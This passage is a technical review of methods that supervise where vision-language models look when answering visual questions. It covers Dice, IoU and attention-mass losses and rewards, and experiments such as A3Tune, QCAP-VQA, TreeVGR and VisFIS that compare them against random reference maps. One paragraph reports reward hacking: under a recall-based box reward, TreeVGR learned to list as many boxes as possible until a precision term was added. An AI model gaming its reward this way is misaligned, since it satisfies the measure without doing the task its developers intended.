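The second term is fixed for a given image, so the loss depends only on the share of attention inside the mask. A model can minimise it by attending to a single patch of the object. In ordinary segmentation, each cell can have a value up to 1 independently of the others, and Dice does penalise a prediction that leaves out part of the object.

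They trained one version of the model without the Dice loss, one with it during pretraining only, and one with it during both pretraining and fine-tuning. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image. HallusionBench uses edited images and figures, and CV-Bench covers spatial relations, counting and depth.

| Dice loss used in | POPE | HallusionBench | CV-Bench, 2D | CV-Bench, 3D |
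|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 85.11 | 40.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Pretraining | 87.34 | 43.85 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 85.18 | 39.22 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The loss helped on three of the four tests when it was used only in pretraining. Keeping it during fine-tuning removed almost all of the gain on POPE and lowered the HallusionBench score below that of the model without it. On extracting key information from receipts, the model scored 51 without the loss, 59 with it in pretraining only, and 33 with it in both stages. SAM's masks outline objects, so they are probably a poor guide to which words on a receipt matter. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that a KL loss preserved accuracy better when its weight decreased during training than when it stayed fixed.

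A Dice loss can also act on attention indirectly. For questions about heart scans, *Learning Where to Look* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that predicts how much of each cell in a 16 × 16 grid belongs to the left ventricle, the right ventricle or the heart muscle. These maps are trained with cross-entropy plus soft Dice. The model selects a map based on the type of question, such as the muscle map for a question about thickened muscle, then multiplies it by a learned strength and adds it to the raw attention scores. Each cell of the predicted map has its own value between 0 and 1, so the map avoids the problem with attention that sums to one.

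On six types of question about one public dataset, average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 90.7% with this component and 86.8% without it. The model had also been trained to locate parts of the heart in an earlier stage. Without that stage, the component still raised accuracy from 86.2% to 88.4%. These comparisons remove the whole component, so they don't show what Dice contributed. Unlike an alignment loss, the component also steers attention at test time.

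### IoU as a score for VQA attention

Selvaraju and colleagues used IoU to test whether HINT also changes where UpDn attends, although HINT's alignment loss included neither IoU nor the attention weights. They measured the overlap between the region with the highest attention weight and the areas people had outlined for VQA-X. The IoU was 0.57 for UpDn trained on VQA-CP and 0.63 after HINT.

A score of 0.57 is fairly high, since object detection benchmarks often accept a box as correct at 0.5, and a rectangular box can rarely match a hand-drawn outline exactly. UpDn's top region was therefore often roughly right, even though its accuracy on VQA-CP was below 40%. This fits Wu and Mooney's observation that models can give wrong answers that depend on the right region. It also suggests that little of HINT's seven-point gain comes from better attention. But the score covers only one region out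 of 36, and an average can hide many complete misses.

In a study with 100 questions, people who saw the attention maps rated the HINT model as more trustworthy in 31% of responses and preferred the original in 16.5%. In the rest, they presumably saw no difference.

IoU values are far lower when the score covers the whole attention map. In *Weakly Supervised Grounding for VQA in Vision-Language Transformers*, Khan, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) studied models trained only on questions and answers, without reference attention. They kept the parts of each attention map above 0.5, treated each connected patch as a separate detection, and compared the detections with GQA's boxes. The table gives percentages. F1 combines precision (how much of what the model selected is correct) with recall (how much of the reference it found).

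| Model | Answer accuracy | IoU F1, objects in the question | IoU F1, object in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 57.09 | 1.67 | 1.27 |
| LXMERT, using image patches | 48.65 | 4.62 | 1.71 |
| Khan and colleagues | 56.65 | 5.96 | 3.94 |

These scores are very low partly because of the measure. On the same maps, an F1 based on simple overlap reached 59.69% for objects in the question, ten times the IoU figure. The model of Khan and colleagues divides the image into only 7 × 7 cells, so an object a quarter the size of a cell cannot have an IoU above 0.25. If attention falls on three separate parts of one object, the procedure also counts three poor detections instead of one good one.

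ViLT had the highest accuracy in this comparison, 66.33%, but the worst grounding. ALBEF, with 64.20% accuracy, spread its attention over almost the whole image, which gave it an overlap recall of 99.9% but a precision of only about 5% for the object in the answer.

Khan and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.479 with VQA-HAT, well above earlier models without attention supervision but barely above the central blob's 0.458. They also tested whether the peak of the attention falls on the right object. The same model scored 34.59%, while using the centre of the image as the peak scored 33.30%. Much of the apparent progress could therefore come from attending to the middle of the image.

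### Where large vision-language models look

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) also uses IoU to compare people with models that answer in free text. The method identifies the parts of the image an answer depends on by searching for a mask, rather than by reading attention weights. Blurring those parts should make the answer much less likely, and restoring them to a blurred image should make it likely again. Many words in an answer follow from grammar alone, so the method considers only the words whose probability depends most on the image.

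The maps did identify influential parts of the image. For LLaVA-1.5 on a set of visually difficult questions, removing pixels in the order given by the map reduced the answer's score faster than with Grad-CAM. The average remaining score was 0.366, compared with 0.679. Xing and colleagues then compared the maps of two models with the human maps in VQA-HAT:

| Model | Soft IoU | Rank correlation |
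|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.010 | −0.201 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.012 | −0.195 |

They conclude that these models can focus on very different regions from people. The soft IoU values alone cannot support this conclusion, because Xing and colleagues do not state how they scaled the maps. If both maps sum to one, a soft IoU of 0.010 means that they share only 2% of their weight. By comparison, uniform attention would score 0.11 against a human map that marks a fifth of the image evenly. But if the model's map sums to one while the human map keeps values up to 1 that add up to 50, the highest possible soft IoU is 0.02, and 0.010 is half of that.

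A compact model map could also score poorly even if it is in the right place. The search includes a penalty that keeps the selected area small, whereas the VQA-HAT maps cover nearly everything a person needs to answer. If both maps are binary, a selection that covers a twentieth of the human area and nothing outside it has an IoU of 0.05.

Rank correlation does not depend on scale, so the negative values seem more informative. However, their sign depends on whether the calculation used the mask or its inverse. In the equations of Xing and colleagues, a low mask value means a pixel is blurred, so the important pixels have low values. If the calculation used the mask itself, the true correlations would be about +0.2, not far below those of the models that Das and colleagues tested. The paper does not say which it used.

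The score also depends on how the map is produced. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) combined attention with gradients across the layers of a vision-language model and achieved a rank correlation with VQA-HAT more than 46% higher than that of earlier methods. A low score can therefore result from a poor map of what the model uses, as well as from a model that uses the wrong evidence.

Xing and colleagues avoided these problems of scale and sign in a smaller analysis, in which they judged by eye whether the focus regions for 100 questions were plausible. Models often failed on spatial and reasoning questions even when they focused on the right region. One model, Cambrian, did well on counting questions although its focus often did not match human intuition. Both findings suggest that overlap with the expected region does not reliably indicate whether an answer is correct.

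### Rewarding the boxes a model names

Many current vision-language models can write the coordinates of a box as part of their answer. A box has hard edges, so computing its IoU requires no cut-off. Reinforcement learning also does not need a gradient through the score. The model generates several responses, each receives a reward, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. Ordinary IoU therefore works as a reward, even though it is useless as a loss on attention weights.

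In the simplest case, the box is the whole answer, and *UniVG-R1* (2025) replaces the usual accuracy reward with the IoU between the predicted box and the correct one. For question answering, *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the relevant boxes in its reasoning before it answers. The model, TreeVGR, receives one point for a correct answer, one for the right format, and up to one for its boxes.

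Wang and colleagues first tried a box reward based on recall, which averages each correct box's highest IoU with any box the model named. The model learned to exploit this by listing as many boxes as possible. They therefore added a precision term, which averages each named box's highest IoU with any correct box. The final reward is the mean of the two terms, so every irrelevant box lowers it.

They tested the model on TreeBench, a set of 405 difficult questions about objects that cover 3% of the image on average. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner are models of the same size that also locate regions before answering, but their reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer.

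| Model | Accuracy | Mean IoU of named boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.0% | not reported |
| DeepEyes-7B | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner-7B | 39.0% | 35.7% |
| TreeVGR-7B | 50.4% | 44.0% |

TreeVGR also raised accuracy from 74.3% to 91.1% on V* Bench, which tests visual search in high-resolution photographs. These gains come from the whole training procedure, which includes a supervised stage with worked examples and a reward for correct answers. Still, the TreeBench results match what better localisation should produce. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 63.3% on questions that require reading text in the image, but only from 20.0% to 22.4% on questions that require imagining another viewpoint, where finding the object is just the first step.

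The precision term also fails to penalize repeated boxes. If a model names the same good box five times, every copy has a high IoU, so the reward does not fall. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026), which also combines an answer reward with an IoU reward, fixes this by matching each correct box with at most one named box. The other four copies then count against the model. *SpatialAfford* (2026) adds up the IoUs of the matched pairs and divides by the number of named or correct boxes, whichever is larger. Five copies with an IoU of 0.9 would earn 0.18 instead of 0.9. *SpatialAfford* also rewards coordinates that are close to the correct ones, which helps when two boxes do not overlap, because their IoU is zero whether they are close together or far apart.

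*SpatialAfford*, which trains models to locate the part of an object that a person would use, treats attention and named boxes as separate targets. One loss aligns the model's attention with a blurred version of the correct box, and the IoU reward applies only to the box in the output. The distinction matters for VQA too, because a named box is part of the text. A model could give the correct box for the banana and still answer "hot dog" because of the question. TreeVGR's reward does not rule this out. It adds the points for the box to those for the answer, so a perfect box with a wrong answer earns as much as a correct answer with a box in the wrong place. *Saliency-R1* (2026) instead rewards the share of a saliency map that falls inside the annotated box, which is closer to rewarding what the model used.

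## Attention mass inside a region

Many references mark only where the evidence is, with no values to match or rank inside the marked area. The simplest comparison is then to add up the attention weights inside the marked region R:

g = Σ_{i in R} α_i

This sum is the attention mass. It lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the weights, so it can be used both as a score and as the basis of a loss. In the banana example, if the region covers the banana and the hand, g is 0.57 for map A, 0.75 for map B and 0.30 for map C. Unlike soft IoU against a mask of ones, g can reach 1 for a region of any size.

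### A score that depends on the size of the region

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, trained the attention of image captioning models with cross-entropy and used attention mass only to evaluate it. This training raised the average mass inside the bounding box of the object named in the caption from 0.38 to 0.43. Uniform attention would have scored 0.32, because the boxes cover about a third of the image, so the trained attention was only 0.11 above that baseline.

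Hudson and Manning use attention mass as GQA's grounding score. They report about 80% for models that attend to detected objects and 43% for models that attend to a grid, and they attribute the gap to the finer choice of regions. Part of the gap may come from the detector, which discards much of the background before the model computes any attention. *LOCUS* (2026) applies the same score, which it calls Attention-in-Box, to current vision-language models. Neither paper trains models on the score.

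### Three losses on the same number

Recent models compute several attention maps in parallel, one for each attention head, and g can differ between heads. Three losses reward a higher g:

- The uncapped loss is −log g, added up over the heads.
- The pooled loss first averages g over the heads and then takes (1 − g)².
- The capped loss is −log min(g/τ, 1), added up over the heads. It is zero once g reaches the threshold τ.

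The example maps have these losses with one head and a threshold of 0.40. The last column gives the squared error against a mask that is 1 on the banana and the hand and 0 elsewhere.

| | Attention mass | Uncapped | Pooled | Capped | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Map B | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Map C | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

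The capped loss penalises only map C. Maps A and B have enough attention in the region, so only the answer loss still affects them. The uncapped and pooled losses would keep moving both maps towards a mass of 1.

Below the threshold, the capped and uncapped losses have the same gradient, which is strong when the region receives almost no attention. At a mass of 0.01, each exerts a total upward push of 0.99 on the region's raw scores, compared with only 0.02 for the pooled loss. The pooled loss, like squared error, is therefore slow to increase attention to a region that has little mass in every head. It also allows a high mass in one head to offset a low mass in another. Two heads with masses of 1.0 and 0.2 average 0.6, which gives a pooled loss of only 0.16, while the capped loss penalises the second head by 0.69.

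### How attention spreads within the region

Like soft IoU against a mask of ones, all three losses ignore how attention is divided inside the region. Squared error does not. For a mask of r regions out of N, Zhao and colleagues write it as

L_MSE = (Σ_i α_i² − 2g + r) / N

The first term penalises concentration, and the second rewards attention mass. The loss has a single minimum, where attention is uniform inside the mask and zero outside it. In the example, a map that splits attention evenly between the banana and the hand has a loss of 0.125. A map with all its attention on the banana has a loss of 0.25, which is hardly better than map B's.

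Training with a mass loss also tends to make attention more uneven. In *Control and Realism*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove that when a gradient step raises the mass through a softmax, the ratio between a stronger and a weaker region inside the mask grows. In map B, the banana already has 14 times the weight of the hand, so a mass loss would widen that gap. The paper studies image generators, where the effect confines an object to a small part of the box it should fill. To counter this, it adds a KL term that spreads attention over the box, most densely near the centre.

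Taking the logarithm before summing, rather than after, has a similar effect. *TVI-CoT* (2026) trains a model that attends to parts of an image while it reasons, with the loss −Σ log α_i over the marked regions. Any marked region with a weight near zero makes this loss large. The loss is lower for map A (2.5) than for map B (3.4), although A has less mass in the region.

Whether even coverage is desirable depends on how closely the reference fits the evidence. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of loss on image classifiers. One rewarded the share of positive attributions (the model's estimates of what supports the predicted class) inside an object's box. The other, an absolute-error loss, trained the attributions to fill the box. Each loss did best on the score it resembled, the first on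 attribution mass and the second on IoU.

They then enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%. Results with the mass loss barely changed, while those with the absolute-error loss became markedly worse. A mass loss lets the model ignore the background inside a loose box, whereas a loss that rewards filling the box trains the model to use that background.

Rao and colleagues also tested both losses on bird photographs in which every waterbird in the training set appears over water. With boxes for 1% of the training images, the mass loss raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and absolute error raised it to 51.1%. On ordinary test images, better localisation more often came with lower accuracy, presumably because the background there is still a useful clue.

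### A3Tune

The pooled loss also comes from image generation. *Training-Free Layout Control with Cross-Attention Guidance* (Chen, Laina and Vedaldi, 2023) uses it to make a generator draw each object inside a user-drawn box. The method computes (1 − g)² for the attention between the object's word and the picture, then uses its gradient to adjust the unfinished picture while keeping the generator's weights fixed.

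*Focus on What Matters* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned this formula into an alignment loss for medical vision-language models. Its method, A3Tune, needs no human annotation. The segmentation model SAM divides a scan into segments, and BioMedCLIP, which matches medical images with text, selects the four that best match the question. A3Tune then picks the 128 attention heads that give the largest share of their attention to the image, averages their maps and sums (1 − g)² over the four segments. It also trains several sets of attention parameters and chooses among them based on the question and the image patch.

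A3Tune rewards even coverage to some extent because each segment has its own term. If the four segments don't overlap, the loss is 3 when all the attention is in one segment and 2.25 when each gets a quarter. A loss on their combined area would be zero in both cases.

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the medical model LLaVA-Med with and without A3Tune on five medical VQA datasets, and A3Tune improved the results on all five. On closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers, accuracy rose from 66.54% to 70.87% on VQA-RAD and from 82.82% to 86.76% on SLAKE. The SLAKE gain is less impressive because the model fine-tuned without A3Tune also reached 86.76% when it used beam search, which keeps several candidate answers open.

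They checked the attention against SLAKE's human-annotated regions, which the main training did not use. The share of an annotated region where attention exceeded a fixed level rose from 0.132 to 0.275, so the automatic segments were good enough to move attention towards the right anatomy. Training on the annotated regions instead, on a subset of 992 questions, improved the answers further.

Performance on SLAKE peaked at a loss weight of 0.1 and fell at higher weights, which Chang and colleagues attribute to excessive alignment and extreme attention maps. The best weight varied between datasets, from 0.02 to 0.12.

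### Stopping at a threshold

Zhao and colleagues designed the capped loss to avoid this decline. Like A3Tune, their method, QCAP-VQA, uses automatically proposed regions, but it stops training a head to attend to them once enough of the head's attention falls inside. They tested it on the English part of SLAKE, with 4,919 training and 1,061 test questions about medical scans.

Zhao and colleagues' model is much smaller than LLaVA-Med. It has a single layer in which the question attends to the image, with eight heads that each spread their attention over 196 patches. They first trained it on the answers alone for 30 epochs, then for another 25 with an alignment loss on some or all of the heads. They gave the baseline the same extra training without the alignment loss. Most results are averages over three random seeds. The threshold was 0.40.

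With the loss on all eight heads, raising its weight from 1/32 to 2 increased the average attention mass inside the proposed regions from 0.67 to 0.77 under the capped loss and from 0.52 to 0.97 under the pooled loss. Accuracy under the capped loss stayed between 83.88% and 84.42%, close to the baseline's 84.23%. Under the pooled loss, accuracy fell from 84.45% at the lowest weight to 82.88% at a weight of 8, where the mass reached 0.99. Under the uncapped loss, the mass reached almost 1 at a weight of only 1/2, and accuracy fell to 82.81%.

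The capped models ended far above the 0.40 threshold, although exceeding it does not lower the loss. Zhao and colleagues point out that the loss stops pushing the mass up only for the heads and questions that have reached the threshold. Since all questions share the same network, training on those still below it probably raises the mass for the others too.

The cap did not improve answers over the baseline. A weak pooled loss did just as well as the capped loss, so the cap's benefit is that the weight needs little tuning. A given weight is also not equally strong in the two losses, because one sums over the heads and the other averages them. Small gaps mean little, since one percentage point is about 11 test questions and two separate series of runs with the capped loss on all heads averaged 84.29% and 83.85%. The pooled loss's decline of 1.57 points is more convincing because it occurred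 with every seed.

These results do not show that A3Tune itself lowers accuracy. The comparison uses a pooled loss that treats the proposals as one combined region, and it leaves out the rest of A3Tune's design.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of supervised heads. Their standard version supervises three, chosen by replacing each head's attention with uniform attention and measuring how much accuracy drops. Choosing heads this way made little difference. The selected heads gave 84.26%, compared with 84.20% for three random ones.

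### Does attention follow the question?

A model can place a lot of attention on organs in general without finding the one that the question names. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of questions about the same scan, such as one about the liver and one about the spleen. Let α and α′ be the attention maps for the two questions, and R and R′ the regions they concern. The measure, which they call question conditioning, is

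QC = 100 × Σ_i (α_i − α′_i)(R_i − R′_i)

The score is the extra attention the liver gets when the question is about the liver, plus the extra attention the spleen gets when the question is about the spleen. If the liver's share of attention is 0.30 for its own question and 0.25 for the other, and the spleen's is 0.04 for its own and 0.02 for the other, the score is 5 + 2 = 7 percentage points. A model that ignores the question scores 0 however much attention it gives both organs, and a negative score means that attention shifts the wrong way overall.

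The regions can be the automatic proposals or the boxes that come with SLAKE. QCAP-VQA never trains on these boxes. Experienced physicians annotated the SLAKE images, according to the survey *Medical Visual Question Answering* (2021). The table averages attention over all eight heads, including those without a loss.

| Loss | Heads with the loss | Accuracy | Attention mass on the named structure | QC, expert boxes | QC, proposals |
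|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.23% | 9.23% | +0.88 | −0.06 |
| Capped | 3 | 84.26% | 10.89% | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Squared error | 3 | 84.04% | 11.02% | +1.12 | −0.28 |
| Capped | 8 | 84.29% | 12.90% | −1.67 | +0.95 |
| Pooled | 8 | 83.47% | 14.06% | +0.87 | +0.38 |
| Squared error | 8 | 83.85% | 14.59% | +1.21 | −0.22 |

Every loss moved attention towards the named structure. But as Zhao and colleagues applied the capped loss to more heads, the shift between questions got worse when measured with the expert boxes and better when measured with the proposals. With all eight heads, the shift measured with the expert boxes was −1.67 points for the capped loss and +1.21 for squared error. This difference did not show up in accuracy.

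Zhao and colleagues suggest that a head can satisfy the capped loss by attending to an area that the proposals for both questions share. Squared error penalises any departure from the full proposal, so it retains more of the difference between the two questions.

That explanation is plausible, but the positive scores are partly an effect of size, since a large organ can gain or lose more attention than a small one. When Zhao and colleagues corrected for the area of the boxes, every model scored close to zero or below. With eight heads, the corrected scores were −0.27 for squared error, −0.42 for the pooled loss and −0.44 for the capped loss. The correction almost removes the large gap between the pooled and capped losses, and there is little sign that any model had learned to shift attention correctly.

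### Errors in the training reference

The proposals were poor. On average, only 11.0% of a proposal's area lay on the structure that the question named, compared with 4.4% of the whole image. The proposals covered about two thirds of that structure, so they were often in roughly the right place but much too large. Attention spread evenly over such a proposal would put about 11% of its mass on the structure, little more than the 9.23% that the model without an alignment loss put there.

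The proposals also distinguished poorly between questions. In 4 of the 15 test pairs, both questions had the same proposal. In one MRI scan, 64% of the proposal for a question about the spleen lay on the liver and 1.2% on the spleen. The capped model with eight supervised heads put 85% of its attention on the liver box when the question was about the spleen. The model with squared error on three heads still put more attention on the liver than on the spleen, but gave the spleen 2.8 times as much as a uniform map would.

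Zhao and colleagues also trained models on mismatched proposals, giving every training question the proposal of a different image. With the capped loss on all heads, QC against the proposals fell from 0.54 to 0.02 on 605 validation pairs, so the original models had learned the link between question and proposal. Yet attention mass on annotated anatomy of any kind was higher with the mismatched proposals (19.53% against 17.38%), and accuracy was no lower. Organs tend to be in similar places from scan to scan, which may be enough to draw attention to anatomy without any information about the question.

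The choice of reference therefore changes which model looks best. Zhao and colleagues ranked 13 model configurations by QC, once against the proposals used as the training reference and once against the independent expert boxes. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.87, so the models that ranked highest against the proposals tended to rank lowest against the expert boxes.

The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from 15 question pairs about 13 images, and its 95% interval runs from −0.96 to −0.04. Four pairs, whose questions differ only in the structure they name, produce most of the reversal. On the other eleven, the correlation is −0.26. Many of the 13 configurations are also variants of the capped loss, so they are not independent tests. The result still shows that agreement with an automatic training reference can rise while agreement with experts falls.

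The source of the reference also matters for ordinary photographs. Jojic and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 8B in their squared-error experiments. Training with boxes drawn by the far larger Qwen3-VL 235B did no better than training with the answers alone, even though the larger model had been given both the question and the correct answer. The labels based on repainting gave the largest gain on questions like those in training.

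### Attention mass as a reward

Reinforcement learning can also use attention mass. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (Ou, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the average attention per patch in the target region with the average over the whole image. If the ratio is x, the reward is tanh(log x), which is 0 when the two averages are equal, 0.6 when the target gets twice the image average and 0.92 when it gets five times. Like the capped loss, this reward offers little for further concentration once the target has enough attention, but it flattens gradually rather than at a fixed threshold. Averaging over patches also prevents large regions from earning more just for their size.

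The SAYO method applies the reward only to the 30% of generated words or word parts that the model is least certain about. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks of general, mathematical and chart questions. All the trained versions also received a reward for the correct answer format.

| Reward | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.64 | 50.49 |
| Correct answers | 60.92 | 53.32 |
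| Attention | 63.96 | 53.77 |
| Both | 64.27 | 54.10 |

Rewarding attention alone improved Qwen3-VL-8B by over four points, about three times as much as rewarding correct answers. The two rewards gave InternVL3.5-8B nearly equal gains. Ou and colleagues report no run with only the format reward, so it may account for part of each gain. The choice of which generated words to reward attention at also mattered, as Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 60.51 when every word was included.

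These gains contrast with the flat accuracy of QCAP-VQA. A likely reason is that Ou and colleagues built their reference from datasets with detailed object annotations. Their models are also much larger and reason in text before they answer, so a better view of the image may help at several steps.

Ou and colleagues also found that SAYO attends more to the target regions than the original model, but they measured this with nearly the same formula they had used as the reward. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence, because the attention reward did not depend on whether the answers were correct. In a separate test on 100 GQA questions, removing Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the relevant region cut accuracy from 14% to 3%. This suggests that the model's answers depend on that attention, although 14% is strangely low for such a capable model.

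## Comparisons on one model and tests with random reference attention

Higher accuracy after training with an alignment loss does not prove that the model learned to attend to the relevant image regions, because the extra loss would change the model's answers even if the reference were meaningless. To separate the effect of the reference from that of the extra loss, researchers can repeat the training with a reference that contains no information about the question. Shrestha and colleagues did this for HINT and for Wu and Mooney's self-critical training, both of which had raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP by seven to ten points.

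### Inverted and random references

Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained UpDn models with four kinds of reference:

- Human references were the VQA-HAT maps for HINT and the regions extracted from VQA-X explanations for self-critical training.
- Inverted references replaced each human score s by 1 − s, so the least relevant regions ranked highest.
- Fixed random references gave every region a random score between 0 and 1 and kept it throughout training.
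- Changing random references drew new random scores in every epoch, or pass through the training questions.

The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Reference | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-CP, test | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT | Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT | Inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
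| HINT | Fixed random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT | Changing random | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| Self-critical | Human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| Self-critical | Inverted | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| Self-critical | Fixed random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Self-critical | Changing random | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |

On the VQA-CP test, the choice of reference made almost no difference. HINT scored between 48.0% and 48.2% and self-critical training between 49.1% and 49.2%. All eight versions differed significantly from UpDn, but within each method no two references gave significantly different results.

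The models also mostly got the same questions right. HINT with human maps agreed with each of its other versions (both right or both wrong) on 90–92% of test questions. The three versions without correct maps agreed with one another slightly more often, on 94–97%. Human maps therefore changed some answers but did not improve overall accuracy.

When the random scores keep changing, their order disagrees with the model's order on any given pair of regions half the time, so HINT's average loss is half the sum of |S_i − S_j| over all pairs. This sum is smallest only when all the sensitivities are equal, so the loss discourages the model from depending on any region more than another. That is the opposite of visual grounding, yet accuracy still rose by eight points.

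### A penalty without a reference

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that both methods help on VQA-CP by making the model rely less on answers that were common in training. Accuracy on the training questions fell by 8 to 14 points in every version. It also fell on VQA v2, where relying on common answers helps because they are the same in training and test.

The drops in accuracy on VQA v2 seem to conflict with the small gain that Selvaraju and colleagues reported for HINT. Shrestha and colleagues trace the difference to the questions used for fine-tuning. They also saw small gains when they fine-tuned on the whole training set. When they used only the questions with human references, as in the VQA-CP experiments, accuracy on VQA v2 fell steadily during training.

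To test the explanation, they designed a penalty that uses neither a reference nor sensitivities. It trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero, including the correct one:

L = BCE(scores, human answers) + λ · BCE(scores, 0)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy that UpDn already uses for answering. With the penalty on a fixed 1% of the training questions, accuracy on VQA-CP was 48.9%, above HINT and 0.2 points below self-critical training with human references. Accuracy was 48.5% with a different 1% in each epoch and 48.2% with all the questions. Shrestha and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion as the subset shrank, so using 1% of the questions was a stronger intervention than it sounds.

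The formula alone does not explain why this penalty helps. If the human answers give a candidate a target of t, the combined loss is lowest at a score of t/(1 + λ). A model that fully minimised the loss would therefore shrink all its scores by the same factor and keep its answers in the same order. The gain must come during training, before the loss reaches its minimum. The penalty pushes each raw score down in proportion to the answer's current score, so the answers the model favours most fall fastest. Shrestha and colleagues report accuracy after eight epochs, when the scores may not have settled.

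They also argue that a model with good visual grounding would improve on both training and test questions. This test is too strict in general, because a model can lose memorised training answers while learning to use the image. The runs with random reference attention are better evidence, because better grounding cannot explain their gains.

### What human references still changed

The similar totals conceal a difference between types of question. The table gives percentage accuracy on VQA-CP.

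| Training | Reference | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | None | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT | Human | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT | Changing random | 67.1 | 13.9 | 46.9 |
| Self-critical | Human | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| Self-critical | Inverted | 73.4 | 11.5 | 46.4 |
| Self-critical | Changing random | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Zero-score penalty, fixed 1% | None | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

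In self-critical training, random references scored 4.4 points higher than human ones on yes/no questions and 2.9 points lower on "other" questions, and these differences cancel out in the total. "Other" questions have many possible answers, so forgetting the common ones helps less and a correct reference is more likely to help. But the zero-score penalty reached 47.8% on these questions without any reference. The human reference therefore seems to have avoided the harm that random regions cause, but added very little benefit.

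Human references improved grounding somewhat. With them, the most sensitive region was not among the three most relevant for 70.24% of correct answers under HINT and 80.22% under self-critical training. Both rates were lower than with the other references. A region picked at random from 36 would fail this test about 92% of the time, so both models did better than chance, but most of their correct answers still failed.

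The rank correlations are less consistent. With HINT, Spearman's coefficient between sensitivities and human scores was 0.102 for human maps, 0.057 for changing random scores and −0.005 for inverted maps, compared with 0.011 for UpDn. With self-critical training, the inverted reference gave a higher correlation (0.058) than the human one (0.034). The zero-score penalty on a fixed 1% of questions had the lowest correlation, −0.105, although its accuracy was among the highest.

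### VisFIS

A model can gain eight or nine points on VQA-CP by forgetting common answers, which could hide a smaller benefit from better grounding. In response, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) introduced a new method in *VisFIS*, along with tests on which forgetting helps less. They put 80% of each question group on one side of the split and 20% on the other, whereas VQA-CP puts each whole group on one side. They also selected models on validation questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set, so they could not tune to the test set's different answer frequencies.

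VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision) adds four objectives to the answer loss. For the question about what the man is eating, with the banana and the hand marked as important, they work as follows:

- The sufficiency objective hides the plate and the window and trains the model to answer "banana" from what remains.
- The uncertainty objective hides the banana and the hand and uses KL divergence to train the model towards equal probabilities for all answers.
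- The alignment objective increases the cosine similarity between the sensitivities and the reference.
- The invariance objective scales the sensitivities to unit length and penalises the absolute values of those for the plate and the window.

Ying and colleagues hide a region by replacing its features with a vector of −1s. Only the alignment and invariance objectives act on a measure of what the model relies on. The other two train the model on altered images.

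They compared VisFIS with HINT and self-critical training on UpDn. The table gives percentage accuracy on test data whose answer frequencies differ from those in training. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes with exact outlines of the relevant objects. The VQA-HAT column covers only "other" questions.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
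| UpDn with random regions hidden | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| HINT | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| Self-critical | 37.31 | 31.61 | 28.26 |
| VisFIS | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random reference | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

HINT and self-critical training no longer helped. This supports the view that their gains on VQA-CP came from forgetting, although Ying and colleagues also trained them differently, from scratch and with a weight of only 0.001 on the alignment losses.

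VisFIS improved accuracy on all three datasets, but with random references its accuracy fell below the baseline. LXMERT, a stronger transformer model, showed the same pattern on CLEVR-XAI, with 73.76% for the baseline, 74.83% for VisFIS and 71.81% for VisFIS with random references. The method therefore does learn from its reference. UpDn's gain of seven points on CLEVR-XAI is probably not typical, because the gain was between 2.4 and 3.4 points on three other random splits of the same data.

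### Which objective needs a correct reference

VisFIS might need a correct reference only because hiding the wrong regions is harmful. To test this, Ying and colleagues gave each of its four objectives in turn a fixed random reference and left the other three unchanged. They used UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, again with changed answer frequencies.

| Objective with a random reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.78% |
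| Sufficiency | 36.70% |
| Alignment | 39.58% |
| Uncertainty | 41.87% |
| Invariance | 44.20% |

Of the objectives, sufficiency depended most on the reference attention. With random regions, it often hides the evidence but still rewards the correct answer, which trains the model to guess from the question. The invariance objective did just as well with random regions, so its contribution seems to be the general effect that Shrestha and colleagues describe.

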